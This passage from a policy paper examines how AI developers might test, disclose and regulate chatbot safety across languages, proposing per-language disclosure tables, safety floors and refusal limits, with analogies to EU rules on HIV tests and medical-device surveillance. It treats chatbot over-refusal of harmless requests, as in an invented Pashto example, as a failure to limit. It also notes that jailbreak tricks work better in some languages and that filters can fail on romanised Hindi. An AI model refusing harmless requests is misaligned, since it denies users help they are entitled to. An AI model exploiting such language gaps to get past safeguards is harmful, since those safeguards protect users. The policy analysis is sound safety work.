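AI companies made their most direct promise on languages, a voluntary one, at the New Delhi summit. India's technology minister announced it on 19 February 2026 as part of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026) lists 11 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The list doesn't include xAI, which makes Grok, or any Chinese company, such as DeepSeek.

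The companies promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to strengthen the evaluation of AI systems across languages and cultures. To meet the second promise, they are to collaborate on flexible tools and benchmarks for under-represented languages and regions (Kumar, 2026, *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*).

It is unclear how far this promise concerns safety. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) interprets it as extending safety testing to other languages. But the minister spoke of ensuring that AI "works effectively across languages and across countries", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). A model can work effectively in Hindi, passing exams and writing good letters, and still give dangerous advice about an overdose. A company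 that tested only for those abilities could reasonably claim to have kept the promise.

It is also unclear what companies must do to keep the promise, and by when. The Asia Group's account says the usage statistics are due by the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027, but gives no deadline for the work on languages. It mentions no list of languages, no minimum amount of testing and no duty to publish results. The Asia Group expects companies to describe their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, in which organisations explain how they manage the risks of AI. That framework is voluntary too, and OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) announced in March that a revised version was coming.

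Some recent work could improve future tests, but none of it is a table of safety results by language. Anthropic publishes its general-knowledge scores by language, and it announced at the summit that it was working with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI on locally relevant evaluations. Bhatia and colleagues praise Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built with Indian community health workers. The workers told the developers which words people use for their symptoms and how long they like an answer to be. In July, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several signatories, cited the commitments in its advice on testing for weapons and cyber risks.

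How well companies kept earlier voluntary promises gives a rough idea of what to expect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the American government starting in 2023. The average score was 52%, and the best was OpenAI's 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on a promise to protect their models from theft. The scores depend on what companies disclosed, so a company that protected its models without saying so would also score zero.

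Bhatia and colleagues want companies to tell the communities they consulted what has improved and by how much. A health worker who spent weeks explaining how her patients describe tuberculosis could then find out whether the next model interpreted those descriptions more accurately. Bhatia and colleagues also want independent evaluations, because companies can currently choose which researchers get access to their models.

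### A one-page disclosure table

A useful disclosure table can be short. The example below is for an invented model in a country whose rule covers six languages or language mixtures. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Language | Harmful prompts | Unsafe answers (%) | Harmless prompts | Refused (%) | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,200 | 2.0 (1.3–3.0) | 400 | 3.0 (1.7–5.2) | Automated, with a sample checked by two people |
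| Hindi | 1,200 | 3.0 (2.2–4.1) | 400 | 5.0 (3.3–7.6) | Automated, with a sample checked by two people |
| Swahili | 600 | 5.0 (3.5–7.0) | 200 | 9.0 (5.8–13.8) | Two people |
| Pashto | 100 | 7.0 (3.4–13.7) | 100 | 22.0 (15.0–31.1) | One person |
| Hindi mixed with English | Not tested | – | Not tested | – | – |
| Tigrinya | Not tested | – | Not tested | – | – |

An aid organisation that works with Afghan refugees could learn from the Pashto row that the model is probably less safe in Pashto than in English, because the two intervals for unsafe answers don't overlap. It may or may not be less safe in Pashto than in Swahili. The clearest problem is over-refusal, since the model refuses at least one harmless request in seven. The organisation might choose another chatbot, or use this one only when a Pashto-speaking staff member is available.

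Above the table, the developer should state the model's exact version, the date, the name of the test set, and whether the test covered the model alone or the finished product with its filters. The developer should also state what share of answers were irrelevant or in the wrong language.

The platforms' mistakes suggest some rules for the underlying file. It should use standard codes for each language and script, and software should reject it if a required row is missing. It should give the number of unsafe answers as well as the percentage, so that readers can redo the calculation. Developers should not be able to substitute countries for languages, but they should have space to explain complications that won't fit any template, such as that their Kurdish prompts were all in Sorani.

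The Frontier Model Forum recommends more detail, with results by dialect or script, type of harm, method of attack and how often graders disagreed. Even 40 languages, five types of harm and three methods of attack would produce 600 results, too many for a page and often too uncertain to use. If the 100 Pashto prompts covered five types of harm equally, each type would have 20. Even if none of the 20 answers about self-harm were unsafe, the true rate of unsafe answers could be as high as 14%. The detailed results are better kept in an accompanying file for researchers, who can combine them across languages or versions of a model.

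The Forum also proposes a datasheet that explains the threat a test is meant to represent, the test's cultural assumptions and how evaluators should handle sensitive material. Ordinary readers would also benefit from knowing the cultural assumptions, because a result for Arabic is less useful to a Moroccan clinic if everyone who wrote the prompts was Egyptian.

### What attackers would learn

The most serious objection to publishing such a table is that it would show attackers which language to try first. The "not tested" rows might attract them even more than the rows with high rates.

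Attackers can already find out much of what a table of safety results by language would show. They can use a translation program to put the same request to a chatbot in 20 languages in an afternoon, and researchers regularly publish results by language. Meta's list of 12 supported languages for Llama 4 also suggests which languages it tested least for safety. A table would still save an unskilled attacker time, and it could cover prompts and models that outside researchers can't test. By reducing the number of requests attackers need to make to a closed model, it could also give the company fewer chances to notice them.

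How much the table would help an attacker depends on the kind of result. Knowing that a model often gives bad advice on chest pain in Pashto would help an aid organisation, but would be almost useless to someone who wants to make a nerve agent. That attacker would benefit from knowing how often tricks get the model to help with nerve agents in Pashto, which the aid organisation hardly needs to know. A rule could therefore require developers to publish results on ordinary safety by language, and to give results on weapons and cyberattacks only to a regulator.

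This separation isn't perfect, because a language with little safety training may be weak in both respects, so the public table would give attackers some clues. But the clues are unreliable. In the AI safety institutes' joint test, French had good privacy results, yet tricks worked better in French than in English. An attacker guided by the privacy results would have avoided French.

The DSA already lets regulators see more than the public. Platforms must publish their assessments of serious risks and their auditors' reports. Under Article 42(5), they may remove information from these documents if it could expose confidential data, create significant security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. They must send regulators the complete versions and explain what they removed and why. This exception does not cover the figures on moderators and accuracy by language. A spammer can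 therefore look up which languages have few moderators, but legislators evidently thought that the public's interest in the figures outweighed this risk.

If a similar exception let AI developers withhold any row they considered dangerous to publish, they would mostly withhold the languages with bad results. Attackers could then identify the weak languages from the word "withheld" almost as easily as from the number itself. A company could also hide an embarrassing result by calling it a security matter. A rule that withholds the whole column of results on weapons and cyberattacks, for every language and every developer, would avoid both problems.

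A developer could still give the public some information from that column by publishing the worst rate in any tested language without naming the language. A worst rate of 2% would be fairly reassuring. If it were 40%, journalists and legislators would know to ask what the company was doing about it. An attacker would learn that a weak language existed, but would still have to find it.

Secrecy also makes testing harder. Translators, graders and their software handle dangerous prompts, and each additional language adds people and chances of a leak. The Forum also warns that export controls on technical information may limit who can see a prompt, and in which countries. A regulator that received full results would need secure systems and cleared staff who read the languages. Sending the results to 27 national authorities would be riskier than sending them to one central office.

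Even a full set of unsafe response rates might not show that office what it most needs to know, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. The Forum argues that tests for weapons and cyber risks should measure this difference, called uplift. For someone who reads only Swahili, the comparison should be with what a Swahili web search would find. If such a search finds little, a vague answer from the model could provide more uplift than the same answer would in English. Attackers who can translate can also use sources in other languages, so a regulator would need to compare the model with those sources too.

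Publishing some weaknesses found by ordinary safety tests may also help attackers. For example, a developer might discover that its filter doesn't work at all on Hindi written in Latin letters. Software companies often get a fixed period, such as 90 days, to repair a flaw before the person who found it publishes the details. A rule could allow a similar delay for such a finding if the developer told the regulator at once. The delay should end on a fixed date even if the repair isn't finished, because people who write Hindi this way would be using the faulty product in the meantime.

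## Setting a minimum standard for each language

A developer can meet a duty to publish by reporting a bad result for Pashto. A minimum standard would also require it to improve that result. The standard could set a minimum level of safety for every language, limit the gap between languages, or do both, as the FDA proposes for pulse oximeters.

### What each limit permits

Suppose a floor allows up to 3% unsafe answers in any language, and a gap limit allows a difference of up to two percentage points between languages. The table applies these limits to five invented models and treats their rates as exact.

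| Model | Unsafe in English (%) | Unsafe in Pashto (%) | Floor | Gap limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.5 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | 0.5 | 2.9 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| C | 9.0 | 10.0 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| D | 1.0 | 5.0 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| E | 4.0 | 6.0 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

If the gap limit is the only requirement, Model C passes even though about one in ten of its answers is unsafe, while Model B fails despite being far safer in both languages.

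D and E could be two candidate versions of the same chatbot. E is worse in both languages, but only E meets the gap limit. If that limit were the only requirement, a company would have a reason to release E.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this problem levelling down. They imagine a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among White ones. Its developer can reclassify some Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once the false alarms become unacceptable, the developer can still close the rest of the gap by reclassifying some White patients as low risk. This helps no Black patients, and some White patients lose the follow-up that would have found their cancer.

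Popular software does something similar. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two toolkits for making algorithms fairer, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, the gap shrank in both partly because results got worse for the group that had been doing better. The software is designed to equalize rates with as little loss of overall accuracy as possible, which usually means changing uncertain decisions in both groups. They also cite research on image recognition in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by making the program miss more cases in every group.

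These programs sort people or pictures into categories, so the results don't show that a chatbot developer would do the same. A company is unlikely to weaken its English safeguards on purpose, because English speakers are often its best customers. It might still choose a version like E, or accept worse English results as a side effect of another change. Readers could not detect either from the size of the gap alone, which is another reason to publish the rate in each language.

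A rule can instead aim to improve results for whichever group has the worst ones. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares this aim with equalising the groups, using a mathematical model of a system that accepts or rejects applicants. Under its assumptions, trying to help the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate, but trying to equalise the groups can. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) adds that developers can often improve a model for one group without harming the others. A minimum standard is similar, because a developer can't meet it in Pashto by making the model worse in English. But once the model meets the standard in Pashto, the developer has no further duty to improve it in that language.

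### Whether to add a gap limit to a floor

If every language must be at or below 3%, no two languages can differ by more than three points, so a gap limit of three points or more would add nothing to the minimum standard. A limit of two points would matter only for models with a rate below 1% in their safest language, which are already very safe in that language.

Even then, a developer could level down. Model B could meet both limits if its developer let the English rate rise from 0.5% to 0.9%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests preventing this by combining equality with a baseline for each group. For languages, the baseline could be the previous version's result, so that the model did not become less safe in any language. Model B's developer would then have to reduce the Pashto rate to 2.5%.

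But this combination can block a useful improvement. Suppose a chatbot's rates are 1.0% in English and 2.9% in Pashto, and an update halves the English rate but leaves Pashto unchanged. The gap grows from 1.9 to 2.4 points, so the developer can't release the update, even though it would make the chatbot safer for English speakers and blocking it doesn't help Pashto speakers.

The best argument for a gap limit is that a fixed floor can become outdated. If English improves to 0.1% while Pashto stays at 2.9%, the developer can do better in at least one language, and Pashto speakers could reasonably ask why they must settle for less. Regulators could respond by tightening the floor every few years. They could also require developers to explain a large gap and plan how to address it, without making a small gap a condition of release. Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise see differences between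 groups as a useful warning but object to using them to choose which model to deploy. They prefer minimum rates for each group.

Another way to keep a standard up to date is to tie it to existing products. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, compares each system with a reference based on two of the safest small open-weight models. A system is rated "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as the reference. This standard tightens as models improve, but it would be too lenient in a language that every model handles badly. If the reference gave unsafe answers to 20% of prompts in Wolof, a chatbot that gave them to 30% could still be rated "Good".

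Any gap limit should also apply between every pair of languages, not only between English and the others. Zhang and colleagues found Grok versions that were much less safe in English than in Bengali. These versions would easily meet a limit that restricted only how much less safe a model could be in Bengali than in English.

### Rare subtypes in HIV tests

European law already sets minimum standards for some diagnostic tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022), which has applied since July 2024, covers tests in the highest risk class, including those that screen donated blood for HIV and hepatitis. The European Commission can set such "common specifications" where suitable technical standards are missing. Manufacturers must follow them or show that another solution is at least as safe and effective.

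HIV has two types, and the more common one, HIV-1, has several subtypes. Subtype B has long been the most common in Western Europe and North America. A manufacturer there that used only local blood samples could therefore produce a test that missed infections more common elsewhere. The table shows the main requirements for a laboratory test for HIV antibodies.

| Samples | Minimum number | Required result |
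|---|---|---|
| HIV-1 positive | 400, including 40 that are not subtype B and at least 3 of each available subtype | All detected |
| HIV-2 positive | 100 | All detected |
| Series from people who were recently infected | 30 series | All samples in which antibodies have appeared detected |
| Ordinary blood donors | 5,000 | At least 99.5% of uninfected donors test negative |

This requirement sets a minimum standard but doesn't limit the difference in performance between subtypes. The manufacturer doesn't have to compare subtype B with the others, because the test must detect every positive sample, whether it is subtype B or another.

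The evidence is still much weaker for rare subtypes. If a test detects all 500 positive samples, its manufacturer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 0.6% of similar infections. But three samples of one subtype can reveal only a severe failure. A test that missed a third of that subtype's infections would still detect all three samples about 30% of the time.

For the usual hepatitis C antibody tests, manufacturers need more than 20 samples of each of the four more common genotypes, but more than five is enough for each of the two rarer ones. For tests that detect a virus's genetic material instead of antibodies, manufacturers can use laboratory-made substitutes, such as copies of the genetic material, when a subtype is rare. Samples are scarcest for variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the human form of mad cow disease. Normally, a manufacturer needs at least ten samples from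 patients, and the test must detect 90% of them. If ten don't exist, the manufacturer must use all the available samples, at least six, and the test may miss one. With six samples, this lowers the required detection rate to 83%.

Manufacturers objected that even the smaller numbers were unrealistic. According to MedTech Dive, the trade group MedTech Europe said some hepatitis C genotypes seemed unobtainable and warned that the supply of tests could suffer. The Commission kept all six genotypes but let manufacturers give a justification if a genotype is unavailable.

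A rule on languages could copy this flexibility by requiring fewer prompts for smaller languages and allowing a shortfall if the company explains it in writing. But unavailability would be a weaker excuse for leaving out a language, because a company can pay Tigrinya speakers to write prompts, while it may be unable to buy blood with a rare virus at any price.

A developer could also use substitutes for languages, such as machine-translated prompts or results predicted from other languages. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model could predict safe responses even in a language left out of the data used to fit it. It scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.940 when no language was left out. Such predictions could help a regulator decide which languages to test, but they are too unreliable to show that an AI model meets a minimum standard.

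The EU rules also require certain genetic tests for HIV to look for two independent regions of the virus, in case a mutation hides one of them. For languages with little test evidence, a regulator could similarly require a second safeguard, such as an emergency message translated by a person.

### Applying a floor of 3%

Suppose a model gives 12 unsafe answers to 600 Swahili prompts. Its rate is 2%, which seems to meet a floor of 3%. But the true rate could be higher, so the regulator should look at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. A common formula for it, the Wilson interval, is:

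upper end = [p + z²/2n + z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96. For 12 in 600, the observed rate is 2% and the upper end is about 3.5%, so the developer has not shown that the model meets the floor. For 30 in 1,500, the observed rate is the same but the upper end is about 2.8%, so the model passes.

A result of 12 unsafe answers in 600 doesn't show that the model fails the minimum standard either. For that, the lower end of the interval would have to be above 3%, and it is about 1.1%. The table shows how many unsafe answers lead to each conclusion.

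| Prompts | Meets the floor | Unclear | Fails the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Not possible | 0–6 | 7 or more |
| 600 | 0–9 | 10–26 | 27 or more |
| 1,500 | 0–32 | 33–57 | 58 or more |

With 100 prompts, even a perfect result leaves the upper end of the confidence interval at 3.7%. A developer needs at least 125 prompts to have any chance of passing.

Lawmakers have to decide who bears the risk of an unclear test result. Requiring developers to prove that they meet the minimum standard gives them a reason to run larger tests. If the regulator had to prove that they fell short, developers would have a reason to run small tests, because 100 prompts will rarely be enough to prove a modest failure. The EU rules on HIV tests put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, and a rule on AI safety by language should do the same for widely used languages.

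This will sometimes fail good models. A model with a true rate of 2% would pass a 600-prompt test only about one time in four, and a 1,500-prompt test about two times in three. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass the 600-prompt test 92% of the time, but if it had to pass in 24 languages, it would pass in all of them only about one time in eight. With 1,500 prompts in each language, it would almost always pass in all 24.

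Developers with unclear results should therefore be able to add prompts, but not to keep adding them until the model passes, because a model that falls short of the minimum standard would then have too many chances to pass by luck. The regulator could allow one extra batch, with its size fixed in advance, and use a slightly wider interval for the combined result.

When a floor is as low as 3%, grading errors can matter more than the number of prompts. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri analysed errors in 400 samples from their test in South Asian languages and found 8.25% false negatives and 3.8% false positives. Errors of this size could easily lead an automated grader to fail a model that met the floor or pass one that didn't. The EU specifications call for manufacturers to resolve conflicting results as far as possible, for example with another test or a review of the patient's diagnosis. For chatbots,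 a second native speaker could review disputed answers before anyone counts them.

### A limit on refusals

A minimum standard also needs a limit on over-refusal, measured on harmless prompts in the same language. Otherwise, a model that refused all 600 prompts in a test would easily meet the standard, because the upper end of its interval would be 0.6%.

China's national standard for generative AI has such a limit. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer.

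The standard requires test questions in every language a service supports, but its test method doesn't require a separate result for each. Evaluators draw a random sample from the whole set of questions. If 5% of the questions were in Tibetan, a service could answer all of them unsafely and still reach 90% overall, as long as no more than about 5% of its other answers were unsafe. Applying the same percentages in each language would prevent this.

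A limit of 5% seems achievable for ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) counted explicit refusals by four models in nine languages, with 400 answers from each model in each language. GPT-4o refused most often, at 2.0% in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. GPT-4o would meet the limit even in Zulu, where it refused eight times in 400 and the upper end of the confidence interval is 3.9%. Questions that sound dangerous but aren't would probably produce more refusals. Even Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's harmless controls were refused between 4% and 9% of the time.

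Counting only explicit refusals would leave another loophole, because a model could answer a harmless Zulu question with nonsense, or in English. The refusal limit should count these answers too. However, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* found that forcing a small Llama model to stay in the user's language could make it less safe. A developer should therefore have to meet the floor and the refusal limit with the same version and settings. Otherwise, it could report unsafe-answer results from a cautious version and refusal results from a more permissive one.

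### Whether a test score can justify a pass mark

A chatbot's unsafe response rate depends on the test, whereas a blood sample can confirm an oximeter's error. The same model might respond unsafely to 1% of easy prompts and 10% of hard ones, so a limit of 3% makes sense only for a particular set of prompts and grading rules. If developers could choose their own prompts, they could meet almost any limit.

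Even with common prompts, the score may not predict harm. MLCommons warns that its tests have "only negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a weakness but a good one doesn't prove that a model is safe. MLCommons also notes that its prompts are artificial and that results vary considerably with the choice of prompts and with errors in automated grading. A pass mark would therefore be a screening test, and a developer shouldn't be able to advertise a pass as proof of safety.

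Manufacturers evaluate HIV tests under conditions closer to real use, because they test them on samples from infected people. For home tests, the EU specifications also require studies with ordinary users, including at least 200 who know they are infected and 400 who don't know their status. At least 100 people must also read results of different strengths, because users can misread a faint line even when the test is accurate. Chatbot developers could similarly ask speakers of each language to describe a medical problem to the chatbot in their own words, then have a doctor judge the whole conversation. This would reveal problems that tests with single prompts miss, such as a model failing to correct a patient's dangerous mistake.

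A pass mark doesn't require proof that the score predicts injuries. The FDA proposed its oximeter criteria without such proof because the readings were clearly wrong. Some chatbot answers are also clearly wrong. For example, advice to treat a heart attack with herbs is dangerous whether or not anyone follows it. But it is harder to say what counts as a wrong answer about a religious dispute.

### Floors only for severe harms

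Governments disagree about which answers are unsafe. *BabelSafe* (2026) takes its test rules from 17 regional regulatory sources because it defines safety by local laws and norms. Its 13 language settings include a separate one for Canadian French, which shows how poorly languages match legal systems. A single minimum standard for French would need rules that work in France, Canada and Senegal.

A government could also use a minimum standard for censorship if the standard covered everything the government called unsafe. China's list of 31 risks includes discrimination and breaches of privacy, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. Under such a broad standard, a developer might have to make its Uyghur or Tibetan service follow the government's political line more closely to keep offering it.

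These problems are smaller if the minimum standard covers only answers that could foreseeably lead to death or serious injury, such as those that encourage suicide, give a dangerous dose of a medicine or tell someone with signs of a stroke to wait until morning. Doctors in most countries would agree on these cases, and published treatment guidelines could provide the correct answers. Developers could still publish their results on insults, copyright and political bias without having to reach a pass mark.

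For such serious errors, 3% would be far too lenient. But a stricter limit requires many more prompts. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, a developer would need at least 765 prompts with no failures. MLCommons' highest grade requires fewer than 0.1% violating answers, and showing that with the same confidence would take more than 3,800 failure-free prompts. A test that large may be feasible in Spanish but is unrealistic in Fon.

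For small languages, a shorter test would be better, with an investigation after every severe failure. A developer might run 200 prompts on suicide, poisoning and medical emergencies and have two native speakers and a doctor review every dangerous answer. The developer could fix the problem and continue if the model had misread an ambiguous word, but if it had encouraged a suicidal person, the regulator could act without waiting for enough failures to estimate a failure rate. This test would be weaker than a statistical floor but would still catch the worst problems.

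### What should happen after a failure

For a moderate failure, such as a proven rate of 5% where the standard allows at most 3%, the regulator could set a deadline for repair. Ninety days might be reasonable if the developer already has training data in the language, though there is little evidence on how long such repairs take. The developer should then pass a test with new prompts, since it might have trained the model on the old ones.

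Repairs may be possible even in languages with little text. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models often answer harmful requests in these languages even when signals inside the model still distinguish them from harmless ones. Strengthening an internal signal taken from better-supported languages made a small Qwen model refuse harmful requests again. The languages with the least text needed the most strengthening, which could also make the model refuse more harmless requests. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on multilingual safety examples, they checked for this problem by measuring refusals of harmless prompts in each language before and after training. They also left 16 languages out of the training to see how it affected them. A regulator could ask for the same evidence.

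Developers could also translate a message into English before the model processes it. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* found that translation and extra processing in English helped smaller models and low-resource languages, but did little for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. As with HIV tests, the regulator could accept any method that reached the required result.

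Until the repair is finished, the product could display a warning in the user's own language that it has failed a safety test. A warning is easy to add and would be enough for many moderate failures. For severe ones, it relies too much on the judgment of users, who may have nowhere else to ask.

The regulator could instead limit what the product does in that language. For example, a company might turn off a feature that interprets medical test results in Pashto but still let people translate letters. Blocking a topic inside a general chat is less reliable, because the product first has to detect the topic, and its filter may work as poorly in Pashto as the model does.

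Refusing release is justified if a model often gives life-threatening advice and no narrower measure would work. Even then, the refusal should normally apply only to the failing language, so that a problem in Faroese doesn't keep a better model from everyone else. Some companies may respond by dropping the language completely.

Blocking a new version can also leave people with a less safe one. If the current version gives unsafe answers to 8% of Pashto prompts and the new one to 4%, enforcing a 3% limit at release would keep Pashto speakers on the more dangerous version. A regulator should allow the new version, with a deadline for reaching 3%, if it is clearly safer than the one it replaces. It could be stricter with a company offering a model in that language for the first time.

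Open-weight models leave less room for such compromises. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't force them to install a fix or turn off a feature. The decision before release therefore matters more, and for severe harms the regulator may need to require the developer to meet the minimum standard before publishing the weights.

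## Monitoring harm by language after release

A model can meet a minimum standard in Pashto and still harm Pashto speakers, because people will ask questions that no test writer thought of. Post-market surveillance deals with the same problem in medical devices. AI developers could copy much of this system, but its reports of harm rarely show whether one group of patients suffers more than others, which is a serious weakness.

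### How regulators follow a device

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again. They usually have 30 days to report, but only five working days if they must act to prevent a substantial risk to public health. The reports go into a database called MAUDE, much of which is public.

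Each of these reports describes a single event. In a periodic safety report, the manufacturer reviews all the events together. Under the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, makers of most moderate-risk and high-risk devices must write one every year or two. It must include the number of devices sold and an estimate of how many people use them and who those people are. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether 50 reported events are many or few.

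A regulator can also require a follow-up study. Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert (2024) note in *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* that the FDA often does so for the riskiest devices. It rarely requires formal surveillance of devices that it cleared by comparison with an older product, and it cleared most AI devices this way.

When evidence reveals a fault, the manufacturer can correct the device where it is, for example with a software update or a new warning, or remove it from use. The FDA counts both as recalls. Of the 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023, 40 had a total of 113 recalls by November 2024, three quarters of them for software faults. Researchers found reports of harm or malfunction for only 14 of those 40 devices, so manufacturers probably discover many faults in other ways.

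### What event reports leave out

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. These reports lacked basic facts more often than reports about devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices (%) | All devices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100 | 90 |
| When it happened | 32 | 22 |
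| Reporter's occupation | 30 | 13 |

These gaps matter because an AI device may work well in one hospital and badly in another. If no report gives a location, nobody can see that the failures come mostly from hospitals with unusual patients or equipment.

Outside researchers also know little about the patients. In the reports on a contraceptive implant studied in *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, a code replaced each patient's age because the FDA treats age as personal information. Drug regulators publish more about patients. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* examined reports on medicines that included two classes of diabetes drug. More than 90% of reports in every database gave the patient's sex. About three quarters gave the patient's age in Britain, Denmark and Canada, compared with 51% in the United States.

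Even complete reports would not give a rate of harm without the number of users. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* found 1,016 reports about a rod that surgeons implant in children with curved spines. The researchers knew only that about 3,000 patients had received the rods by 2019, and guessed that another 3,000 had received them since. That would mean about one report for every six children, but if the real total were 12,000, it would be about one for every twelve.

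The number of reports also depends on how willing people are to file them. More than 98% of the reports about AI devices concerned fewer than five products. Babic and colleagues point out that the makers of these products may have been more diligent than others. Both reports classed as deaths in the database contained statements that the device was not involved.

Biased performance is especially hard to detect through user reports. An oximeter that reads two percentage points too high on dark skin still displays a plausible number, so neither the nurse nor the patient has a reason to report it. Similarly, a chatbot that recommends herbs for chest pain in fluent Pashto doesn't look broken to the person using it.

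### A follow-up study on skin cancer

Regulators sometimes know before a device goes on sale that they have too little evidence on one group. This happened with DermaSensor, a handheld device that the FDA authorised in January 2024 for doctors who are not skin specialists. It shines light on a suspicious patch of skin, uses an AI program to analyse the light that comes back, and advises the doctor to monitor the patch or investigate further.

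Innolitics' *DEN230008* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. In the main study, the device flagged 95.5% of 224 cancers and severely abnormal moles. Of the 1,005 participants, 97.1% were White and seven were Black. The evidence was most limited for melanoma in people with darker skin. Melanoma is the most dangerous of the three cancers the device looks for, but only 12 of the 48 melanomas and severely abnormal moles were in patients with skin types IV to VI on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how easily it burns and tans.

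The device flagged 10 of those 12, while doctors without it would have caught eight. This was encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval for the device's detection rate runs from about 55% to 95%, so it could miss anywhere from one in 20 such cases to almost half.

The FDA allowed the sale with a label warning that there is less evidence on melanoma in these patients, and that doctors should rely mainly on their own concern when deciding whether to refer them. According to The Hospitalist, the agency also required the company to do further tests "in patients from demographic groups representative of the U.S. population", including groups with few melanomas in the earlier studies.

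The company started a follow-up study in October 2024. The registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study*, gives a target of 396 patients aged 40 or over with possible melanomas. Doctors will assess some patients with the device and others without it. BiotechHunter's copy of the entry lists April 2027 as the expected end of main data collection, almost three years after the device went on sale. No results have appeared so far, including in DermaSensor's *Clinical Compendium 2025* (2025), the company's summary of its evidence, which repeats the warning about darker skin.

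The study may not settle the question even then. It admits people of any ethnic group but sets no minimum number with darker skin. In the earlier study's analysis of melanoma, 48 of 961 lesions (5%) were melanomas or severely abnormal moles, and a quarter of these were in patients with skin types IV to VI. At the same rates, 396 patients with one lesion each would add about 20 cases, only five of them in patients with darker skin. The study also excludes the palms and soles, where melanoma often appears in people with dark skin, because the device isn't meant for use there.

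In March 2026, the FDA set firmer terms for similar devices used by dermatologists. Its Federal Register order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), requires manufacturers to collect data after the sale unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence is sufficient. The data collection plan must include requirements for starting the work, enrolling patients and reporting progress. The label must also identify groups for whom the manufacturer has not validated the device.

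When there are too few testers to fully evaluate a chatbot in Tigrinya before release, a regulator could let the developer offer it on similar terms. The conditions should include a minimum number of conversations with Tigrinya speakers, a deadline and a duty to publish the results. They should also state what happens if the developer misses the deadline, such as turning off medical advice in Tigrinya. A requirement to study "representative" users would not be enough, because a developer could meet it with very few Tigrinya speakers.

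### What AI law and incident databases record

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths and serious harm to health, to national authorities. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. The Act set this date before the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems. The article doesn't cover ordinary chatbots, which aren't high-risk.

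Article 55 places a separate duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. They must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A developer might therefore have to report a death that followed bad medical advice in Pashto, but only if someone told the developer about it.

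Neither article requires a developer to record the language of the conversation. Reporting templates set the details, and they are easier to change than the law. The European Commission published a draft template for high-risk systems in September 2025 and has a separate one for general-purpose models. Both should have a mandatory field for language.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The term covers events such as injuries from a loss of control over a model, not ordinary bad advice. The report must include the date and a short description of the incident, but it need not state the language involved.

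Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on the press. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the EU wants its reporting system to align with the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers incidents from news coverage. The non-profit AI Incident Database also links its entries to press reports and records the language of each report, which may differ from the language in which the AI failed. For example, an English-language newspaper can report a failure that occurred in a Korean conversation. There seems to be no published count of incidents by the language of the conversation. Even if there were one, it would miss failures in communities that few journalists cover.

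### Language tags and complaints

An AI incident report should give the language and variety of the user's message, its script, any mixing of languages, the language of the answer and the exact version of the model. Medical device reports often lack basic facts because someone has to look them up and type them in. A chatbot company can fill in most of these fields automatically from the conversation, if the user agrees to share it.

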